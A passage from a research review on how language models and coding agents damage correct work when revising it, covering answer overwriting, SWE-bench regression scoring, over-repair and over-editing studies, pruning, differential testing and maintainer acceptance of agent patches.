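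*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of the meaning, while language models can judge all of it but offer no guarantees. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined 138 revisions of code for drawings, made with feedback from a fallible checker. Some of the feedback that led to errors was wrong, and some was correct but too vague to guide the change.

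The idea of the gate is easier to transfer, because it only requires keeping the draft unless evidence shows that the revision is better. Saunders and colleagues did this for summaries, with a model as the judge. But the judge will let through any false attribution it misses, so there is no reason to expect a break rate near 1%.

### Revising as answering again

Models also spoil correct answers that nobody has criticised, so bad criticism cannot fully explain broken drafts. When asked to revise, a model may partly answer the question again and replace the old answer with the new one.

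*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with paid online workers. Models and workers first answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it, without any new information about the question. They estimated the 1-to-10 ratings that accompanied 908 film reviews, matched explanations to answers for 709 mathematics questions, and answered 250 questions about the order of events.

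When the five models revised their own film ratings, each model's mean squared error rose, by 5% to 29%. The workers' error fell by 18% on average. In mathematics, the models' accuracy barely changed, while the workers' rose from 83% to 88%. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested separately, fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

The researchers also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, and repeated the comparison ten times. In mathematics, revised answers were about as accurate as fresh ones for four of the five models and slightly less accurate for Claude. The revised explanations also resembled the model's fresh explanations more closely than the first ones had, whereas the workers' explanations moved slightly the other way. Tao and colleagues therefore describe revision as a pull towards what the model would have produced by itself. However, on questions about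 the order of events, Claude's revised answers were right 54.8% of the time and its fresh ones 53.0%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This result goes against their account, although their text says there is no such case.

The film ratings fit the explanation less well than the paper suggests. Claude's fresh ratings had an error of 1.59, the same as its first ratings, but its revised ratings had an error of 2.05. Moving the first ratings towards the fresh ones could not alone have raised the error that far. The instructions probably caused some of the increase, since they presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. With a neutral instruction to change a rating only for a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

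Zhang saw a similar effect when 11 models revised the same yes-or-no answers under five different instructions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. When the instructions pressed harder for a change, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

Tao and colleagues prevented most of the damage by reliably telling the models whether each mathematics answer was right. The models then kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers. They were much worse at repairing wrong answers, finding the right one in only 17% to 41% of cases. Random guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time.

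### Re-solving, scaffold and content

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured how much of the gain from revision comes from the reviser solving the problem again. One model wrote a draft and a stronger one revised it. The stronger model also solved each problem alone, and it "revised" an empty placeholder under the same instructions as the real draft. For a multiple-choice question, the placeholder was a dummy answer with an arbitrary letter, and for a programming problem it was a function that did nothing. The total gain then splits into three parts:

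- re-solving = score alone − score of the drafts
- scaffold = score with the placeholder − score alone
- content = score with the real draft − score with the placeholder

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote correct drafts for 50.6% of 1,054 programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 61.1% alone, 87.0% with the placeholder and 83.9% with the real drafts. The 33.3-point gain from the drafts to their revisions is the sum of 10.5 points from re-solving, 25.9 from the scaffold and −3.1 from the drafts' content. These two models are pair 1 in the table. In pair 2, Gemini 3 Flash revised drafts by GPT-4o-mini. GPQA and HLE are collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

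| Test | Pair | Drafts right | Right after revision | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 61.6% | 79.3% | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | 2 | 33.3% | 87.4% | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE | 1 | 12.6% | 20.2% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE | 2 | 11.3% | 37.5% | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Programming | 1 | 50.6% | 83.9% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| Programming | 2 | 28.5% | 78.1% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

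On the multiple-choice tests, re-solving accounts for most of the gain, and the content effects could all be due to chance. In programming, revising a real draft gave worse results than starting from an empty function, perhaps because a weak program leads the reviser to keep its faulty structure. The very large scaffold effect is harder to interpret because the model was told to review carefully and look for errors when it had the placeholder, but not when it worked alone. Nobody tested those instructions without a placeholder.

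In the paper's detailed counts for the multiple-choice tests, the two revisers broke 66 of the 89 correct drafts on questions they had answered wrongly alone, but only 12 of the 207 on questions they had answered correctly alone. Most of these breakages look like the reviser replacing a right answer with its own wrong one, although some of the correct drafts on HLE were probably lucky guesses.

In programming, by contrast, the revisers broke only 12 of the 318 correct drafts for problems they had failed to solve on their own. Evidently they could keep and use a working program, even though weak drafts did harm on balance.

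With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini revised Gemini 3 Flash's answers to GPQA, and accuracy fell from 89.9% to 57.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone, so the good drafts helped it a lot, but it still overwrote many of them.

Both studies suggest that revising without new evidence often means solving the problem again, so a right answer is most at risk when the reviser would have got it wrong from scratch. This might also explain some of the rewriting in code review. The studies differ on how much the draft matters. In the mathematics test by Tao and colleagues, seeing the draft made almost no difference, while Ning and colleagues found that it could help or mislead the reviser considerably.

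Neither study measures damage inside a long output, because each scores a single result, such as a letter, a rating or whether a program passes its tests. If a reviser corrected one paragraph of a report and needlessly rewrote three good ones in its own style, neither study would measure the loss. The revisers also received no specific complaint about one part of a draft, so the studies can't show whether such a complaint would have stopped them from changing the rest.

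*Reviser* (2026) provides some evidence from short texts. It compares two small models of equal size, trained on the same data. One rewrites the whole text, and the other edits it by writing only the changes. When asked to make biased wording neutral, the rewriting model altered more text that should have stayed the same. But returning the text untouched scored slightly higher than either model, and when asked to paraphrase, the editing model left most texts nearly unchanged.

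## Bug fixes in software repositories: rerunning the tests that passed before

Damage is easier to find in a large software project than in a long text, because the developers have usually written hundreds or thousands of tests for existing features, and anyone can rerun them after a change. Here the draft is the project's code, and the critique is a bug report or a request for a change. The reviser is a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Its revision is a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and add.

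### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The usual way to score such patches comes from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They collected problems that the developers of 12 popular Python projects had already solved, so each task comes with the developers' own patch. They ran the project's tests without and with that patch to produce two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS contains the target tests, which fail without the patch and pass with it. PASS_TO_PASS contains the regression tests, which pass both times. A test that passes without the patch and fails with it is on neither list, since the developers evidently meant to change what it checks.

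The agent receives the code and the problem report but not the two lists of tests. SWE-bench counts the problem as resolved only if every test on both lists passes after the agent's patch.

OpenAI argued in 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, no longer measures what the best models can do. Newer collections still use the two lists, but for harder tasks. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) describe a patch that passes the first list and fails the second. An agent running GPT-5.5 was working on Meltano's toolkit for building programs that move data between systems. It added a method that puts batch-processing settings into a program's list of configuration options.

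| Test | List | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the reported problem | FAIL_TO_PASS | fail | pass |
| `test_add_sqlsink_and_get_sink` | PASS_TO_PASS | pass | fail |

SWE-bench counts a problem as unresolved if the patch breaks a test that passed before. It gives the same verdict to a patch that does nothing, so readers can't tell from the share of resolved problems how many patches did damage. They would need separate results for the tests that passed before.

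SWE-bench also normally runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. A patch can therefore break another part of the project, or behaviour that no test covers, and still count as a success.

### How often patches break passing tests

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) measured breakages in a project with unusually strict tests. They gave seven agents 199 requests to extend or reorganise Scorch, an open-source framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. Most of Scorch's tests generate random inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted reference, usually the PyTorch library. Almost all the requests were for new features and included an instruction to write tests for them. Every request also included an instruction not to run the test suite, although nothing prevented the agents from doing so. A patch passed if all the old tests and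 all the agent's new ones passed.

The table gives shares of all 199 patches for five of the agents.

| Model | Passed | Broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 19–27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 45% |

Yan and Kjolstad state the two Claude figures in the last column. The others follow from the share of each agent's failures that involved a broken existing test, which ranged from 44.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 65.4% for Gemini. For GPT-5.5, that range only narrows the figure to between 37 and 53 patches.

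Agents that completed more tasks generally broke fewer existing tests, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing tests about as often.

In 19 of GPT-5.5's failures, every test the agent had written passed and only an existing test broke. If the agent's own tests had been the only check, these 19 patches would have counted as successes, and its pass rate would have been 68% instead of 59%.

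These break rates come from agents that mostly worked without test results. Even among the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, only 33 of 129 ran any tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead told four agents to run the tests and make sure none failed. They used 404 multi-hunk bugs, which need coordinated edits in at least two separate places, or *hunks*. Most of the bugs were in Java programs. Their agents were older than most in *TensorBench*.

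| Agent | Model | No failing tests left | More failing tests than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 1.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-cli | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 10.4% |

The low figures for the first two agents suggest that running the tests prevents a lot of damage, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with *TensorBench*.

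The last column is a net figure rather than a break rate, so repaired tests can hide broken ones. This hardly matters for Claude Code, which left no failing tests in 375 cases and so can have broken something in at most the other 29. Its break rate is between 1.7% and 7.2%. For Gemini-cli, the same reasoning gives a range of 11% to 54%, which is too wide to be of much use.

The column also leaves out patches that did not compile, 25 of which came from Gemini-cli. In practice these are the most disruptive patches, since no test can pass on a program that does not run.

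Nashid and colleagues also report averages, which are misleading in a different way. Qwen Code's patches left the number of failing tests unchanged in 58% of cases, but one patch added 543 failures. That patch raised the average increase from about 0.1 to 1.5, which the researchers describe as one or two new failures per repair attempt.

### Style fixes: when new warnings cancel old ones

The benchmark *OmniCode* has a similar problem with its score for fixing style. In these tasks, an automatic checker has listed warnings about a file, and the agent has to remove them without breaking the program. The score is

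(warnings resolved − new warnings) / original warnings

with a minimum of zero. If any test fails, the score is zero regardless of the warnings.

Suppose a file has nine warnings and three agents each submit a patch.

| Patch | Warnings resolved | New warnings | Tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | all pass | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| B | 9 | 3 | all pass | (9 − 3)/9 = 0.67 |
| C | 9 | 0 | one fails | 0 |

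Patches A and B get the same score, although A added no problems and B added three. Someone who wants every original warning gone might prefer B, and someone who wants to review as few surprises as possible would prefer A, but neither could choose from the score alone.

Patch C did everything requested but broke something else. Scoring it zero is a sensible penalty, but an agent that never edited the file would also score zero, as would one that resolved two warnings and added five. The formula also treats all warnings alike, so an agent can fix a trivial warning and introduce a serious one without lowering its score.

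### Choosing which tests to rerun

Running all the tests before submitting a patch can prevent damage, but on a large project it can take too long. Running only the tests next to the changed file is quick but misses damage to features elsewhere that depend on that file.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that works out in advance which tests a change puts at risk. It reads the project's Python files without running them and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests belong to which code. It finds the last of these mainly by name, so that `test_prices.py` goes with `prices.py`. When a file changes, the tool gives each connected test a score:

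score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

The weight depends on the kind of connection, and the confidence depends on how reliable that kind of connection usually is. The researchers set both by hand and adjusted them later. Suppose an agent changes the shipping function in `prices.py`. A test that checks this function directly has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores 0.97. A test for invoices, which call the function indirectly, has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, so it scores 0.66. A test that only imports the changed file scores 0.49. The tool selects the highest-scoring tests, up to 50 by default.

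The agent gets only 20 lines of instructions and a text file that lists the relevant test files for each source file. The instructions are to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair whatever fails. Because the tool never runs the program, it misses connections that arise only while the program is running.

Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. They compared three versions of the agent. The first had no special instructions. The second was told to follow test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test before the code that has to pass it, but had no map. The third was told to follow test-driven development and had the map. Any version could finish without submitting a patch.

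| | Plain agent | Instructions only | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke a test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Regression tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Regression tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |

The main result is that the map reduced the share of broken tests by 70%. But the number of patches that broke something barely changed, and their share of submitted patches rose from 30% to 34%. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count tests because breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. That is a fair argument, but counting tests makes the result depend on a few patches that each broke many tests.

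The agent with the map broke 407 fewer tests than the plain agent, and two problems from the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of these. On one, the plain agent broke all 322 regression tests and the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, the plain agent broke all 80, and the agent with the map submitted nothing. Excluding these two problems, the plain agent broke 1.8% of the tests and the agent with the map broke 1.7%.

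When a patch breaks every test, the most likely cause is a mistake that stops the code from loading. Running almost any test would reveal it, so the map may have helped mainly by getting the agent to run tests at all.

The instructions without the map appeared to make matters worse. Alonso and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that long instructions left the small model less room for the code. However, four patches account for 683 of the 799 broken tests, and on two of those four problems the plain agent had submitted no patch that could break anything. The difference depends on so few patches that it could easily be chance.

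The paper also attributes the slightly lower number of resolved problems to the agent holding back when the map showed a risk. But the agent with instructions alone held back on 25 problems, compared with 26 for the agent with the map, so the map is unlikely to be the reason.

A second trial tested a different small model on 25 problems. The model resolved 8 problems with the map and 6 without it, and broke no tests either way. The difference is too small to show whether the map helps agents resolve problems.

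Alonso and colleagues propose a combined score, which is the share of problems resolved minus the regression rate times a factor above 1. How the two agents compare depends on which regression rate is used. With a factor of 2 and the share of broken tests as the rate, the agent with the map scores about 25 and the other about 19. With the share of problems on which the patch broke something, both score −21.

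### Can a patch resolve a problem and still break something?

Alonso and colleagues report that no patch in the first trial both resolved its problem and broke a regression test. They conclude that correct fixes and regressions rarely occur in the same patch, so a tool that holds back harmful patches will hold back few correct ones. If this were generally true, collateral regressions in code would be rare, because patches that do damage would seldom fix anything.

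The finding may be true by definition. Under SWE-bench's rule, a patch that breaks a regression test cannot count as resolved. Alonso and colleagues define "resolved" as passing all the target tests, so under their definition a resolved patch could still break a regression test. But they evaluated the patches with SWE-bench's standard software, which marks a patch as resolved only if it passes both the target tests and the regression tests. They don't say whether they used that mark or compared the two sets of results themselves.

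They seem to have used the mark. If resolving a problem and breaking a test were unrelated, about 9 of the plain agent's 86 patches would have done both, and about 10 in each of the other versions. Zero in all three versions is hard to believe, even though better patches probably break less. The Meltano patch passed its target tests and broke an old one, and GPT-5.5's 19 patches to Scorch did the same, with the agent's own tests as the target. The researchers have published their logs, so anyone could settle the question by counting the patches that passed the first list and failed the second.

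### When the next request builds on the damage

SWE-bench resets the project after every patch, but in real use each change builds on the previous ones. Cuadron and Gupta tested this situation in the main experiment of *BOBA*, which also supplied the patches for their test of reviewers. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent worked through each chain in order, starting a fresh conversation for every request, and was never told whether its work was right. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. The original developers' patches pass every hidden test at every step, so an agent can complete each request without breaking an earlier one.

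Over the ten models' first attempts, agents broke a previously passing test in 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or 2.5%. Each chain has 20 requests, and on average agents broke a passing test at least once in 35% of chains, ranging from 23% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 43% for Kimi K3. If every request carried an independent 2.5% risk, the figure would be 40%, so the breakages cluster slightly in certain chains.

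In 1,153 of the 1,403 cases (82%), the patch passed all the tests for the new request. This is the clearest evidence that it is not rare for a patch to fix one thing and break another.

Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 read each failed request and assign a cause. At the first failure in a chain, when everything before it still worked, the most common cause for every model was damage to existing behaviour, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures, depending on the model. These labels are rough, since two judge models given an earlier set of failures assigned the same label only 55% of the time. The test results alone show a similar pattern. Depending on the model, 31% to 45% of the chains with a failure first failed because a previously passing test broke, and another 4% to 8% because a test broke and the new request also failed.

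Most of the damage was to the agents' own work. The judge blamed damage to existing behaviour for 1,251 failed requests in which an older test broke. In 1,111 of these (89%), the broken tests included one for an earlier request in the same chain. In only 126 were all the broken tests from the project's original set. This is probably because agents can run the original tests and notice when they fail, whereas the tests for earlier requests stay hidden. The agents ran some tests before 97% of their submissions, but a successful run barely lowered the chance that the new request had failed.

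In one chain, GPT-5.6 added a set of decorators, which are markers that change how a Python function behaves. The next request was to make them stackable, so that several could apply to the same function. The agent searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations" and saw that the decorators dated from the latest commit, which was its own. It concluded that nobody could depend on them yet and redesigned them, which broke two tests from the earlier request. A developer who remembered that request would have known which behaviour the decorators had to keep.

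Models with similar success rates can differ in how often they break things. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash both ended about 51% of their chains with every test passing, but Fable 5 broke a passing test at some point in 40.5% of its attempts, compared with 30.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The final score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count damage that the agent repaired before the end of the chain.

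Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and most of those did so within one or two requests. The unrepaired faults made later work harder. To measure this, Cuadron and Gupta had each model retry requests that followed an unnoticed failure, this time starting from the original developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% of these requests on the developers' code and 25.0% on its own faulty code. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 13.5% and 28.5%. The difference for Fable 5 was smaller and could be due to chance.

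When the researchers told an agent that a submission had failed and allowed one repair, the share of chains completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points. The share of chains in which a passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points, which a count of completed chains would not show.

Jin and colleagues compared the two situations bug by bug. Their collection contains 100 chains, nearly all of three related bugs, from 54 Python projects. For each bug, the agent started once from code that contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs, and once from code that contained its own. One chain comes from DSPy, a library for building programs on top of language models:

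1. For the second bug, the developers' patch changed four files. GPT-5.5 also edited a fifth, `functional.py`, where it made a function return text instead of raw bytes.
2. The third bug required a change to `functional.py`. Starting from the developers' code, the agent fixed it.
3. Starting from its own code, the agent tried to fix the third bug again. Four tests that had passed before now failed.

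Jin and colleagues blame the extra edit for the four failures. This is plausible, but the agent wrote a new patch in each run, so its two attempts at the third bug may have differed in other ways.

Across seven models and three ways of managing the agent's memory, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' code and 36.5% when they started from their own. The size of this drop is uncertain because the same paper also groups the results by the collection each bug came from, and there the drops are only 2 to 10 points, which cannot average out to a 22-point drop. In both breakdowns, agents did worse on their own code.

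Jin and colleagues examined 318 later bugs that an agent with the simplest memory setup could fix on the developers' code but not on its own code. In 40% of these cases, the new patch broke a test that had passed before. In 25%, the bug remained but nothing else broke, and in 34%, the agent produced no usable patch.

When the researchers could trace a failure to a single file that both patches changed or should have changed, the earlier patch had left out something necessary about nine times as often as it had made extra edits like the one in DSPy. In one case of omission, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced a reported bug with a script but left the faulty file unchanged. Its patch for the next bug in that file then broke several tests that had been passing.

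## Code fixes that pass the tests but change too much

In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) describe a repair that passed every test but did damage. They collected 200 bugs that developers had introduced while changing working code in Java and Python projects, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to repair them. In the setup that worked best, the model was given the faulty function, the failing tests and the change that had caused the bug, and could retry after a failed attempt.

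One of the bugs, RegressionBug-101, is in a program that decodes messages from devices that report their position. In one kind of message, one byte gives the type of status, the next four give the device's time and two more give the status itself. The buggy code tried to read the status even when the message had already ended. The developers fixed this by adding a single check that at least two bytes remain before the program reads the status.

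GPT-4o added six guards. Three are redundant, because the bytes they check are present in every valid message. Another skips the time if fewer than four bytes remain, and this one does harm. Suppose a message breaks off in the middle of the time, so that only the bytes `66 2F` are left after the status type:

1. The guard on the time requires four bytes and finds two, so the program skips the time. Its place in the message doesn't move.
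2. The guard on the status requires two bytes and finds two.
3. The program reads `66 2F`, the first half of the time, as the status and stores it in the position record.

No test contains a message that breaks off at this point, so the whole suite passes. The draft would have raised an error that someone could notice on such a message, but the revised program stores a false status instead.

Ho and colleagues call this kind of failure over-repair. Two of the researchers sorted 59 failed repairs by cause and classed 7 of them (11.86%) as over-repair. That percentage isn't a reliable estimate for all failures, because the sample seems to underrepresent bugs for which no patch passed the tests. Of the 161 bugs GPT-4o failed to fix, 93 were of this kind, and the other 68 had a patch that passed but was wrong. The make-up of the sample suggests that only about 16 of the 59 cases came from the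 93.

The researchers also gave each failure only one label. In RegressionBug-150, the program took a maximum in two places where it needed a minimum. The model corrected one and deleted the block of code containing the other. That block runs only when a certain file exists, and the tests never create it. The researchers counted this case under "weak test suite", although the patch also removed far more than it should have.

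In RegressionBug-2, GPT-4o's repair undid an older one. The developers of a library for ZIP archives had made it skip entries with a recorded size of zero, to prevent read errors in some files. But some archives record the real size later, and with the new rule the library read only one of six entries. The developers fixed this by limiting the rule to entries that don't record their size later. GPT-4o instead removed the rule, which made the failing test pass but also removed the protection against the original errors.

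Extra edits can also be harmless. The model fixed RegressionBug-69 correctly whether or not it saw the change that had caused the bug, but without that information it also altered similar code unrelated to the bug. Both patches were correct, so the 11.86% does not include this over-editing.

### Undoing one edit at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured unneeded edits on a much larger scale. They used 6,728 patches that 18 models had written to resolve problems from SWE-bench Verified, all of which passed their target and regression tests. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if all the tests still passed without it.

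In their example, the function `parse_date` should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error. An agent's patch contains the fix, an input type check, a leftover debugging log line and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four changes is needed to pass it.

The method can err in both directions. If two blocks each prevent the same crash, the program still works if only one is removed, so both count as unneeded even though one has to stay. If an agent needlessly renames a variable in two blocks, undoing the change in only one block breaks the program, so both count as needed. The result also depends on the tests, which may not cover everything the developers wanted.

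The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 21% of the extra edits were code, while 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' own patches.

These averages give a patch with one block the same weight as a patch with twenty. The share of unneeded code is much higher when counted by block. The method marked as unneeded 3,753 of the 14,591 code blocks written by agents (26%) and 434 of the 1,317 written by developers (33%). Unneeded code is evidently concentrated in the larger patches.

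### Clutter, untested fixes and unrequested changes

To find out what each block of unneeded code does, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call it. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developers' patch. The table covers the 3,559 blocks they could check.

| What happens without the block | Blocks | Share | Likely meaning |
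|---|---|---|---|
| No script shows a difference | 408 | 11.5% | harmless clutter |
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' patch behaves as if the block were there | 1,263 | 35.5% | wanted behaviour that the tests miss |
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' patch behaves as if the block were absent | 1,586 | 44.6% | a change nobody requested |
| Behaviour changes, but the comparison is mixed or matches neither version | 302 | 8.5% | unclear |

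The paper emphasises that 89% of unneeded code blocks change how the program behaves, but this includes the 1,263 blocks that do what the developers' own fix does. Collateral regressions are most likely to be among the 1,586 unrequested changes. Even these are not all faults, since an agent might handle a malformed input more sensibly than the developers did. No human reviewers have judged the blocks, so the number of harmful ones is unknown.

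The average share of needed code is 2.3 percentage points higher in the agents' patches than in the developers' when judged by the tests alone. The scripts reverse this result if blocks that match the developers' behaviour also count as needed, putting the developers 4.5 points ahead. This second comparison favours the developers because any block of theirs that changes behaviour necessarily matches their own patch and so counts as needed. If every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, the agents lead by 0.8 points.

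Mistakes in unneeded code are also harder to notice. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in some of the patched programs and ran the tests the agents had written, which caught 73% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code.

### Where the extra code comes from

The researchers traced each of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step that had last changed it and had a model label the purpose of that step. Steps in which the agent wrote its fix accounted for 83% of the blocks. Only 154 (4%) came from debugging steps, though the researchers had expected much of the unneeded code to be left over from debugging.

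Later revisions explain little of the unneeded code. Code written while revising a fix was unneeded 29% of the time, compared with 25% for code from the first version. To check whether agents keep adding code after they should have stopped, the researchers cut each run off at the point where the agent's own tests first passed. This reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269.

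More capable models do not necessarily over-edit less. Across all 18 models, the share of problems resolved was unrelated to the amount of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, resolved almost the same share (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, a collection of larger tasks, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

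This shows when agents write the extra code, but not why. Goel and colleagues planned to test whether instructions to preserve existing code would reduce the extra code, but did not run the experiment.

### Why pruning removes needed code

If a fix includes extra code from the start, an obvious remedy is to remove that code afterwards. A simple program could undo each block of changes in turn and leave it out if the tests still pass. But in everyday work nobody has the benchmark's hidden tests, so the program has to rely on the project's existing tests and any that the agent wrote.

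The existing tests passed on the draft despite the bug, so they would still pass if someone removed the entire fix. In RegressionBug-101, pruning with only the old tests as a check would remove all six guards, including the one the program needs. Adding a test with a message that ends after the time would prevent pruning from removing the necessary guard but still let it remove the harmful one. Pruning is therefore safe only if the tests cover everything the fix is supposed to do.

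Goel and colleagues tried this on 2,495 patches for which the agent had written usable tests. The table compares three ways of removing unneeded code. A block also counts as needed here if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. In the self-audit, each model reviewed its own patch and dropped any edits it could not justify.

| Method | Unneeded blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still passed the hidden tests |
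|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |

Even with both sets of tests, about 460 of the 863 code blocks that pruning removed were needed and about 400 were not. Pruning broke 10.9% of the patches, all of which had worked beforehand. Yet the average share of needed code in a patch rose from 93.6% to 97.5%, so a score based only on the target flaw, excess code, would rate the pruning as a success.

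The self-audit did much less damage but left most of the unneeded code in place. Its figures come from a larger set of patches, so the comparison is only approximate. For a patch that already works, the audit looks like the better choice, because a redundant check usually does less harm than a missing one.

### When a difference is not a fault

Goel and colleagues' scripts use a form of *differential testing*, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This method can expose damage that nobody thought to write a test for. The table shows the same kind of comparison, done by hand, for RegressionBug-101, with the developers' fix as the reference. Trying to read past the end of a message raises an error.

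| Bytes left after the status type | Developers' fix | GPT-4o's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | reads the time and the status | the same |
| 4 or 5 | reads the time, skips the status | the same |
| 2 or 3 | raises an error | skips the time, reads part of it as the status |
| 0 or 1 | raises an error | skips both |

With two or three bytes left, the model's patch is clearly wrong, because it records a status that the device never sent. With none or one left, one version rejects the incomplete message and the other keeps whatever arrived before the break. Either might be acceptable unless the project's requirements cover incomplete messages.

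Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined how 33 studies and audits decide whether a patch is correct. They note that a difference between the output of a patched program and that of the reference is strong evidence of a fault only if the input is valid and the requirements determine the result. Two correct programs may return different permissible outputs or treat unspecified inputs differently, and the reference itself may contain mistakes. In one of the studies, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that had been labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and the other six were false alarms.

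Wu and colleagues also discuss PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Running all the developers' tests, not just the few test files SWE-bench normally uses, exposed 68 faulty patches (7.8%). Differential testing flagged 260 patches (30%), including 215 that the full set of developers' tests had missed.

People then inspected 77 of the flagged patches. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51, so between 29% and 95% of the sample could be faulty. The true share is probably above 29%, but counting every difference as a fault would exaggerate the damage.

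Turning differences into permanent tests carries the same risk. The SWE-ABS project used the developers' patches to help write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. On review, the team found tests tied to details of the developers' solution in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests.

Tests generated from the draft have a different weakness, since they may require behaviour that the fix has to change. They can still protect existing features. In a study of one repair system, adding such tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. They improved incomplete fixes in two cases and worsened them in two.

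### Would maintainers accept these patches?

A project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they can object to damage that the tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. PRs, or pull requests, are proposals to add a patch to a project. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

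Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that had already been merged. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, with the newest using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they could not respond to criticism as a human contributor would.

Maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch because it broke other code, but also because it failed to solve the problem or was badly written, so the result doesn't measure collateral regressions specifically. The category for broken code was meant for patches that change unrelated code and break it. A harmful guard inside the function being repaired, as in RegressionBug-101, would more naturally count as a failure of the main fix. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' tests and knew that the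 patches had passed an automatic check, so they may have missed some damage.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, with tasks for which maintainers wrote the grading criteria. One criterion, "regression safety", is that the patch must not break anything that already exists, which the benchmark checks by running commands in the project. Another, "scope", is that the patch must change only what it needs to. To check this, maintainers can limit which files a patch may change and how many lines, or have a model check that the edits stay within a particular function.

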